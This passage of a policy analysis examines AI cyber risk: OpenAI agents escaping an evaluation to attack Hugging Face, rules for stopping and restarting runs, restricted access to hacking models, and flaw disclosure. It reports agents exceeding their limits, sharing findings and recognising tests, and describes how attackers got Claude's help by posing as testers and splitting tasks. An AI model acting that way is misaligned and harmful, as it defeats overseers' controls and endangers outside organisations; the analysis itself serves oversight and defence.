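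The agencies want operators to have policies for shutting down a run when there is unintended activity, when controls fail, or when monitors stop working or have been tampered with. A run should therefore stop when nobody can monitor it, even if there is no sign of misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the July evaluations. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools.

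OpenAI also expects responders to pause an activity after one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule's weakness is that a person or an automated system must first rate the alert as severe. A network scan during a hacking test might not get that rating, and the alert OpenAI's staff had on 27 June was about scanning.

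Thirty minutes may also be too long. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents' failures could unfold faster than people can react. The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected run and pausing similar agents, and OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems. False alarms will interrupt some legitimate work, but a paused agent can usually continue where it left off.

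Once the agents have stopped, staff should preserve the evidence before they clean up. The agencies' list of evidence includes the model's weights, the test environment, tamper-resistant logs and actions that the controls rejected. Green advises companies to check in advance that their usual deletion and privacy rules allow this. People should verify the key facts, with help from models outside the family that misbehaved, and find out whether similar agents did the same.

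### What to show before restarting

The agencies say that before a restart, the operator should rebuild from versions of the model and software that it has verified, and repair or report any flaw that the agents used. It should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record who decided to restart and what remaining risk they accepted.

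Before its restart on 7 July, OpenAI met some of these conditions, such as reporting the flaw. But the leaders of the response hadn't understood the message board, so they couldn't have made an informed judgement of the residual risk.

Replaying June's events wouldn't have been enough either, because it would have tested only the old route, and the agents got out on 8 July through a different flaw. Following the agencies' advice to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them might have revealed that flaw. If it hadn't, live monitoring could still have limited the damage.

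### One alert, three decisions

Suppose a laboratory is running a ten-day hacking test. On the third day, an alert shows an agent probing the laboratory's own network. Each idle day costs $50,000, and a break-in at an outside company would cost that company $10m. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A one-hour pause costs about $2,000, so it is worthwhile if it removes at least a 1-in-5,000 chance of a break-in. A four-day stop costs $200,000, so it has to remove at least a 1-in-50 chance. The person on call therefore needs very little evidence to pause the test, and the decision about a longer stop can wait until someone has investigated the alert.

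During the pause, staff discover that the probing was outside the agent's written limits and that agents in other runs have been sharing what they found. This is at least a near miss. Staff pause every similar agent, tell leadership and preserve the logs. After two days, the engineers have closed the route and want to restart. Others want another week to attack the repaired controls, test the monitors and replay the incident.

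| Decision | Cost of idle time | Chance of a break-in | Idle time plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the test | $0 | 15% | $1.5m |
| Stop for two days and close the known route | $0.1m | 10% | $1.1m |
| Stop for nine days and meet the restart conditions | $0.45m | 3% | **$0.75m** |

On these figures, the nine-day stop is best. Continuing would be cheaper only if the chance of a break-in were below 7.5%. Nobody can estimate this chance precisely on the third day of a test, but staff may be able to say whether it is nearer 1% or 10%.

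The laboratory pays for the idle time, while the outside company suffers the break-in. If the laboratory considers only its own costs, continuing looks best in every row of the table. This is a good reason to set the conditions in advance rather than leave the choice to people with a deadline.

OpenAI let its test continue after the similar alert of 27 June, and its agents kept administrator control of the internal service for about another week. Stopping the test that day might not have protected Hugging Face, since the later stop and repair did not. OpenAI's decision about how to restart the test probably mattered more.

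### What the laboratories and AISI changed

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for their results) on the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment work. On 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards, and some other research was slowly restarting. OpenAI linked these changes to the incident and to the expected abilities of GPT-6 Astra. In its public summary, OpenAI doesn't name the people who may stop a run or approve its restart.

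Anthropic had already halted its own hacking evaluations in July. It later applied the same caution to internal use, with a 14-day wait before using new models in research.

AISI responded to its own incident by disabling its staff's access to the most capable models, and then made three commitments. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of getting it by default. AISI is introducing live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's limits. It will also design tests assuming that an agent may exceed its instructions, and check that agents can solve the task in the intended way.

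On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* and the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* both describe this as a resumption, but connect it with American limits on foreign testers' access to new models. The Indian Express also reports Narayan's confidence that access would continue. Neither article gives the July incident as the reason for the gap. The announcement is therefore good evidence that AISI had models to test again, but not that it had met any conditions for restarting safely.

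AISI's autumn test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network shows more clearly what had changed. AISI again made a configuration error, but this time internet access was off, so the error affected only the simulation. AISI may find it easier to limit the effects of its mistakes than to prevent them.

### Do tighter tests hide what a model can do?

Evaluators run permissive tests so that developers don't underestimate a model. If restrictions make a dangerous model look weak, the developer may release it with poor safeguards and harm far more people than the test would have. AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes how capable the agent appears, so restrictions can distort a result.

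However, a tester can limit where an agent's actions reach without limiting its tools, computing power or willingness to attack. The autumn test was run without internet access and still revealed that the two models could take over the network.

Some abilities, such as finding leaked passwords or deceiving a stranger, depend more on the outside world, but even these may be testable without real victims. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Mythos 5 had tried roughly the same kind of attack on a real project in July.

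A simulation can still mislead if the agent recognises it. In April, an agent that AISI had put in a sealed environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the operators, despite countermeasures. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better, or more recklessly, than it would elsewhere. If only a test with a live connection can settle the question, the tester could use accounts and systems whose owners have agreed to take part. Otherwise, the developer can treat the result as a lower limit on the agent's capability and choose safeguards for a more capable model. These safeguards may be too strict, but that would mostly affect the developer and its customers, whereas an escape would harm outsiders.

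The complaint about delay is stronger when the work helps defenders. British officials used frontier models in a series of exercises to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which staff then repaired. Every week without such a model leaves similar flaws open to attackers. But looking for flaws in one's own systems doesn't require an agent with open internet access and no safeguards. A laboratory can stop its most dangerous tests and continue the safer work, much as OpenAI kept smaller training runs and evaluations going in August.

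Stopping a test also reduces the time a laboratory has to use its lead over open-weight models, which follow closed ones within months. A nine-day stop takes up a small part of that time, but a stop of several months could take up all of it. This favours short, clear restart conditions over an open-ended pause.

### Who should decide to restart

The agencies leave the decision to the operator's leadership, though they recommend that independent auditors assess the operator's controls. The operator knows the most about its systems and can act fastest, but it also wants the results, and its staff may have to admit that an earlier decision was wrong.

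A laboratory should be able to stop a test without anyone's permission. It should also be able to restart a test without outside approval after a near miss that never left its own network, provided that the person who signs off didn't run the test. If agents have harmed an outsider, or reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, an independent reviewer should first confirm that staff have explained the incident, that the repaired controls withstand attack and that someone is monitoring the test. The laboratory would still choose what to research.

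Reviewers would need experience with these systems, and there may not be enough qualified reviewers to respond within days. A developer could reduce the delay by arranging the review and giving the reviewer access before the test, for example by using embedded assessors, who work inside the company.

The reviewer must also be free to examine anything relevant to the restart. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research examined a period that began on the day OpenAI resumed its evaluations, so their review couldn't show whether the company should have resumed them. AISI, which had investigated its own incident, said it also intended to work with METR on an outside review and that the two were still settling its scope.

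So far, outside review after an incident has depended mostly on the operator's consent. The British government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed", in Narayan's words. He didn't say whether a laboratory would have to wait for the review before restarting.

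## Deciding who may use dangerous capabilities

After testing a dangerous model, a developer has to decide who may use it. Attackers and defenders want many of the same abilities. A model that can find the weak point in a hospital's network would help both the hospital's security team and a thief. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the hospital gets no help, and the thief only has to wait until someone else releases a similar model.

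### From full release to none

The table lists the main choices, from the most open to the most closed. Developers usually combine several of them.

| Option | What it prevents | Cost to legitimate users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Only what the model refuses, until someone retrains it | None | Nobody can monitor or recall the copies |
| Refusals and misuse filters for everyone | Easy misuse by anyone with an account | Blocked security work | Attackers disguise their requests or split them up |
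| Identity checks | Anonymous misuse, and easy return after a ban | Less privacy; no access without the right documents | Attackers use stolen accounts or front companies |
| Trusted access for checked defenders | Strangers using the riskiest abilities | Paperwork and waiting | An approved user misuses the model or loses control of an account |
| Early access for maintainers of critical software | Attackers getting the ability before widely used software is repaired | Everyone else waits | Repairs take longer than the head start |
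| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Defenders get no help | Someone steals the weights, or the model acts on outside systems without instruction |

Models learn to refuse requests during training, so removing the filters may do little for a defender whose work the model itself refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in a test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2.0% with the filters removed for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95%. To serve these defenders, OpenAI had to build a more dangerous model and restrict who could use it.

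Filters for the general public have to be strict, because the developer knows little about who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work. SecurityWeek reports that anyone can use Claude Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but that its filters block simulated attacks and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

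Anthropic tested how much its filters block at different levels of access by running Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the public filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With the filters set for approved defenders, 46 attempts were blocked at some point and four succeeded. With the filters set for approved attack testers, nothing was blocked and the model completed 34 attempts. These results show that the filters can recognise this kind of attack, but not how often they block legitimate work.

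A developer can also give people a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Since 21 August 2026, Anthropic's business customers have been able to have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a user can then try to steer the model towards an attack. A hospital with nobody trained to direct a hacking model may also prefer this arrangement. However, a detailed list of flaws would also help a thief who submitted someone else's code.

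Keeping a model inside the laboratory protects outsiders only if the laboratory can contain it, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it didn't plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

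The partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, including by simulating attacks. Anthropic promised up to $100m in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4m to open-source security organisations.

Starting with large software suppliers made sense, because one repair to an operating system can protect every hospital that installs it. But hospitals also have systems of their own, and the first group included few such organisations. When Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries on 2 June, it acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware hadn't been well represented. For most partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major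 attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Public bodies also had to wait for access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access in June. According to CyberScoop, members of Congress asked at a closed briefing whether the American government was using Mythos and what CISA's status was.

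On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with filters on its riskiest abilities, and gave Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5. The US government then suspended all access to both models through an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved. A defender that relies on a restricted model can therefore lose access to it without having done anything wrong.

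Access has widened considerably since then. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals, which had covered only its weaker models. Individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply for Mythos models. Two days later, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans and said it would send engineers to help protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. By late November it was charging vetted users $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the original price.

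Glasswing's partners found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic had estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it held back only the model's strongest hacking functions, which it gave first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

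The next group to get access would be members of Daybreak Blue, the more basic of two access levels OpenAI offers to vetted defenders. OpenAI made their access depend on its own confidence that the model was properly calibrated, so a hospital in this group couldn't tell how long it would have to wait.

Everyone else got a model that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get past the refusals about 59% of the time. The filters might still block the request, and ten attempts would give OpenAI more chances to detect the attacker through its monitoring. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

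OpenAI warned that its checks might pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. When this happens, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a business running Astra through its own software will find that the task has stopped.

A split release gives the public the rest of the model's abilities months earlier than a restricted one like Glasswing. But an attacker with an ordinary account then uses the same underlying model as the testers, and only the safeguards block the dangerous functions. A new way around those safeguards could suddenly expose these functions to the public, which could not have happened with Mythos Preview in April because the public had no access to it. Anthropic later accepted the same risk with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards.

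### How the companies check applicants

Anthropic's programme now has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Most approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
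| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

An individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm also needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work for a client.

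In-house and government attack testers must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. This partly addresses the problem that an attack looks the same whether or not the target has agreed to it. But Anthropic still relies on the applicant's word about each test, and a well-funded attacker could set up a real company and wait a year.

The rules are also meant to prevent thieves from using an approved account. Applicants must attest that they use more than a password to log in and that they replace their software access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic's systems enforce some of these requirements by withholding access until the settings comply. OpenAI has required individual members of Daybreak to use physical security keys since 1 September.

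Even for approved users, Anthropic bans extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. It normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, usually for 30 days with Mythos models, which is awkward for defenders who handle confidential records. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a way for others to store the data themselves.

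Even a two-day decision is slow for a hospital under attack. Hospitals should therefore apply for access before they need the model, and developers should offer a faster route for victims that haven't applied.

### Watching for misuse after release

Even good checks let some attackers through, so the developer has to keep looking for misuse, close attackers' accounts and warn the people in danger. Anthropic had to do all three in mid-September 2025, when it detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group responsible, which it named GTG-1002.

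Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

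Single requests gave little away, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second. Claude was also taking in far more data than the text it produced, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information. (Anthropic first wrote that there were thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected this the day after publication.)

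The investigation took ten days. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations "as appropriate", and informed the authorities and industry partners. It published a report on 13 November, about two months after it detected the campaign. It didn't say how long the campaign had been running before then, or how many of the targets it had told.

Ten days is a reasonable time to spend tracing a careful spying group, but it is too long for a target to wait for a warning. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed between one and four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, break in and start exploring. Closing the first account immediately might have alerted the attackers before Anthropic found the others. Warning a target privately is less likely to alert them, so a developer should usually do so as soon as it can identify the target, even if it is still investigating.

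Outside experts mostly doubted how much Claude had done by itself. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, says the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction. Anthropic reported that Claude had invented some findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, asked why attackers should get so much more cooperation from models than he does.

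These doubts matter for predicting future attacks, but they hardly change what Anthropic owed the targets. Even if Claude did only half the work, the company still had to close the accounts and warn people.

Another complaint related to that duty is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has hit them (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Anthropic could warn the targets it knew about, but it could see only what the group did with Claude. Without the indicators, anyone the group had attacked by other means had no traces to search for.

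Closing an attacker's account also doesn't stop them from opening one with another developer. According to Axios, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities, told Congress that companies need quick, confidential ways to warn one another and the government. The work is also growing. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers 37 labelled groups, according to an index of threat reports.

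### Open weights and the time that restriction buys

The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, and if it publishes a safer version, attackers can keep the old one.

Openness also helps defenders, as it helped Hugging Face after the July break-in. Defenders can run the model on their own computers without applying to anyone or sending confidential records to another company. A copy that a hospital has already downloaded will keep working even if a government orders the model switched off. Researchers don't need the developer's permission to look inside the model, retrain it or repeat one another's experiments on the same version.

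Open models also limit how long restrictions on closed ones can help. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, close to the low end of AISI's range of four to seven months for hacking tasks. The time that this leaves defenders for repairs is roughly

time for repairs = lag − time to admit defenders − time to find the flaws

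Suppose the lag is five months and a hospital needs one month to find its flaws. If the developer takes two months to admit the hospital, two months remain for repairs, but if it takes four, none remain. A slow, careful admissions process can therefore use up the advantage it is meant to give.

Glasswing came close to this problem. Vetted defenders outside the selected group could apply for direct access to Mythos models from 6 October, six months after the first partners were announced. If an open model had matched Mythos Preview after four months, attackers would have had it in early August, two months before those defenders could apply. If matching it had taken seven months, those defenders would have had only a one-month head start.

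The comparison is rough because the lag may change. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would have given the October applicants two to eight months before then. Defenders who never got access also benefited if they installed the fixes made by Microsoft, Apple and the other partners.

Once comparable open models are widely available, strict filters on a closed model stop fewer attackers but obstruct just as much defensive work. Developers should plan to relax these filters for defenders before then, and keep the tightest limits for abilities that open models still lack.

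### Who gets protected first

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has given the two companies power over who may use the best defensive tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that restricted access lets the companies make money from a dangerous ability while keeping it from criminals.

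The charge is correct about who holds the power. But someone has to choose who gets access in any restricted release, and the alternatives are to give the model to attackers at the same time as defenders or to give it to nobody. Choosing by how many people a repair would protect is sensible for the first few weeks. It works less well after that, because a regional hospital or water company will never affect 100 million people, even though an attack on it could kill patients or customers.

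The effect on competition between security companies is harder to defend. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products, were launch partners and could work with Mythos Preview months before most of their rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Claude, were also partners. These partners may well have deserved their places, since so much of the world runs on their software, but Anthropic was choosing among organisations it does business with. Anthropic now also decides which security services may use its restricted models, because a firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers.

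Anthropic's October rules are fairer than its April invitations because they specify what evidence applicants need, usually specify how long a decision should take, and let rejected applicants reapply after seven days. OpenAI chose not to name Astra's corporate testers, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it selected them fairly. Some secrecy may protect the testers from attack, but OpenAI could still publish how many there are in each industry and country.

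Government involvement solves only part of the problem. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, so a European power company's access depends partly on officials who don't answer to European voters. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be best suited to this kind of work. Such a body could decide the order in which applicants get access and hear complaints from those left out, while the developer could still suspend an account it suspected of misuse.

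## Reporting software flaws that models find

Anyone who uses a capable model to search widely used software will soon find many flaws in code that other people maintain. The usual way to handle a flaw is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. Security researchers worked this way long before models could find flaws in bulk.

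### From finding a flaw to publishing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a free library for reading medical scans will run an attacker's code if it opens a damaged file. She first confirms the flaw by making a file that triggers it and noting which versions are vulnerable. She then looks for the maintainers' private security address and reports the flaw there, because a post on their public bug tracker would also alert attackers. If nobody replies, she can ask an outside coordinator, such as a national computer emergency response team, to help.

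Next she and the maintainers agree on a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maintainers write a fix, test it and release an update. Finally she publishes the details, so that hospitals know why they should install the update and other programmers can look for the same mistake.

The disclosure deadline exists because attackers may already know about the flaw, and a private report gives a busy or careless supplier little reason to hurry. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws, defended its deadlines on both grounds. The maintainers risk the flaw becoming public before they fix it. The researcher risks helping attackers if she publishes too early and leaving users unknowingly exposed if she waits too long. Hospitals suffer most of the harm in either case but have no part in the negotiation.

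Releasing the repair is risky too, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 days after a repair before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team has stopped waiting because attackers using AI can now learn almost immediately from the repair how to exploit the flaw. Publication can also bring attacks quickly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of publication, and five more groups were using it within seven days.

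### What the companies have found and repaired

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. They cover flaws that Claude models found in open-source software up to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
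| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Repaired | 629 | Maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, so the share should rise, but work is also piling up before it reaches maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had come through their review. Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) listed just over 29,000 possible flaws as of 8 October, with about 6,000 reviewed. The next published count added nearly 9,000 possible flaws but only about 400 reviews.

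Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without having the firms check them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The firms rejected about 6% of what they reviewed. If the direct reports were wrong equally often, maintainers received about 190 false ones.

Google's figures come from several teams and don't add up to one total. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, runs a separate tool that produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. According to *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026), the tool found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days during one investigation. Its work has led to 12 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, and about a dozen more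 flaws were going through disclosure in August. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from Google's repair agent during its research phase.

OpenAI's largest number is also the hardest to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that its Codex Security tool had scanned 30,000 codebases by June, and that more than 500,000 findings had been "automatically determined to be fixed". That is a program's judgement, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 629 repairs by maintainers. In November OpenAI also reported 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 81 new ones in the Firefox browser, according to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

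Outsiders have checked only part of this. The six firms that review Anthropic's findings are independent of the model but work for Anthropic. Mandiant's own consultants reproduce the flaws that its tool marks as confirmed. Public CVE entries and accepted repairs are better evidence, because anyone can inspect them. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later check the published details against the fingerprint, but they can't use it to confirm that a flaw is real.

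In June the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public list of flaws with what Anthropic had promised. It counted 27 repaired flaws and 10 others that Anthropic hadn't published, although they had passed the 90-day deadline.

### Three disclosure policies

The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Project Zero's policy of 13 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

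| | Anthropic | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 90 days, repaired or not; 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | None; publication usually needs the maintainer's consent |
| **Human check before a report** | Generally, but not for its opt-in scanner | High standards for proof and impact, but no rule on who checks | A security engineer reviews every report |
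| **Proposed repair** | Included where possible | Not promised | Not promised |
| **Flaws already under attack** | Seven days, with a possible seven more | Seven days | May publish without consent |
| **Limit on reports to one project** | Tries to agree a pace before sending many | None | None |

Seven days is often too short to repair a flaw. Google justifies the deadline by arguing that attackers compromise more devices every day, and that a supplier can at least tell users how to protect themselves, for example by switching off the vulnerable service.

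The ordinary deadlines are more controversial. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old 90-day deadline assumed that people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Models can now help with fixes, and Anthropic is seeing more cases of someone else finding the same flaw.

Project Zero accepts a similar argument but is moving more slowly. The suppliers it consulted warned that a sudden change would expose flaws while they were still improving their repair processes. They also thought some suppliers might give up on an impossible deadline. These are good reasons for a transition. Anthropic will reach a 30-day deadline for serious flaws a year before Google does, although it may still grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. Project Zero has abolished its equivalent extension,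 partly because it now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

OpenAI's policy is the most lenient towards maintainers, but it gives slow ones the least reason to hurry. It allows OpenAI to publish the flaw if a maintainer hasn't acted diligently, but sets no deadline.

Maintainers also have to believe that a deadline will be enforced. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws remained unpublished after its 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The delay may well have protected users, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences may not take the next one seriously.

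### What happens when 400 reports arrive

Suppose the image-handling library described earlier has a larger team that can repair 10 flaws a week, and a developer sends it all 400 confirmed reports on one day. (These figures are invented.) The team needs 40 weeks to repair them all. After 90 days, or just under 13 weeks, it has repaired about 130. If the developer keeps to its 90-day deadline, it publishes the other 270 while attackers can still exploit them.

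Pacing the reports would avoid this. The developer could send about 130 at once and 10 a week after that, and the team would repair each flaw within 90 days of receiving the report. But the last repair would still come in week 40, and the developer would hold some flaws for about 27 weeks before telling anyone. If attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding any given unrepaired flaw, they will find about 70 of the 400 before the team repairs them. Pacing doesn't reduce that number, because it doesn't make the repairs faster.

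Ranking the reports does more good for less money. Suppose 40 of the flaws would let an attacker take over a computer. A team that repairs those first will finish them in four weeks, just inside Anthropic's new limit. If it takes the reports in random order, about 27 of the 40 will still be unrepaired after 90 days. If attackers are equally likely to find every flaw, repairing the worst ones first prevents the most harm. Project Zero refuses to vary its deadlines by severity because severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, which is a fair argument about when to publish but doesn't apply to the order of repairs.

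Ranking flaws by severity depends on accurate ratings, and Anthropic admits that its scanner can overstate severity. Deadlines can also change which flaws get fixed first. Vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline might lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others.

The whole queue of reported flaws gets shorter only if maintainers repair them faster. In a hypothetical case, paying maintainers could double the hours they have for the work, and including a tested repair with each report could let them handle three times as many reports.

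| Help given | Repairs a week | Weeks to finish | Unrepaired after 90 days | Unrepaired after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 271 | 357 |
| Pay for maintainers | 20 | 20 | 143 | 314 |
| Tested repairs | 30 | 13 | 14 | 271 |
| Both | 60 | 7 | 0 | 143 |

With tested repairs and a 30-day deadline, the team misses the deadline for as many flaws as it did with no help and 90 days. A developer that cuts its deadline to a third therefore has to triple the speed of repair to leave the maintainers no worse off. Shorter deadlines may still be right if attackers find flaws much faster than before, but models' ability to write repairs isn't enough to justify them. Maintainers have to be able to accept those repairs at the same pace. They need to check that a repair doesn't break anything else, and a model's own tests may miss the same problem that the model did.

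Maintainers can sometimes avoid the queue by removing access to risky code. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an example in OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers. Anyone who could connect to it could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, a new version made about a fifth of the code unreachable without logging in. Such a change protects users from flaws that nobody has found yet, but it won't work for code that everyone needs.

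Few projects are likely to receive 400 reports from one developer. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each. But maintainers also receive reports from other companies and from individuals with their own models, so one company's promise to pace its reports does not limit the total.

### Whether a developer owes help as well as notice

Maintainers used to complain mostly about the quality of AI reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, calls the AI reports of about 18 months ago "appalling". In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), he says that the reports he received from Anthropic were as good as people's and sometimes better, even without human editing. He finds them most useful when they come with a working exploit, because an engineer can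 then verify the flaw right away.

A small test supports him. Professional attack testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner and judged only one invalid. But 11 duplicated known flaws or other findings, and a maintainer has to read a duplicate before discarding it. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. Google has staff to read these reports, but a volunteer project may not.

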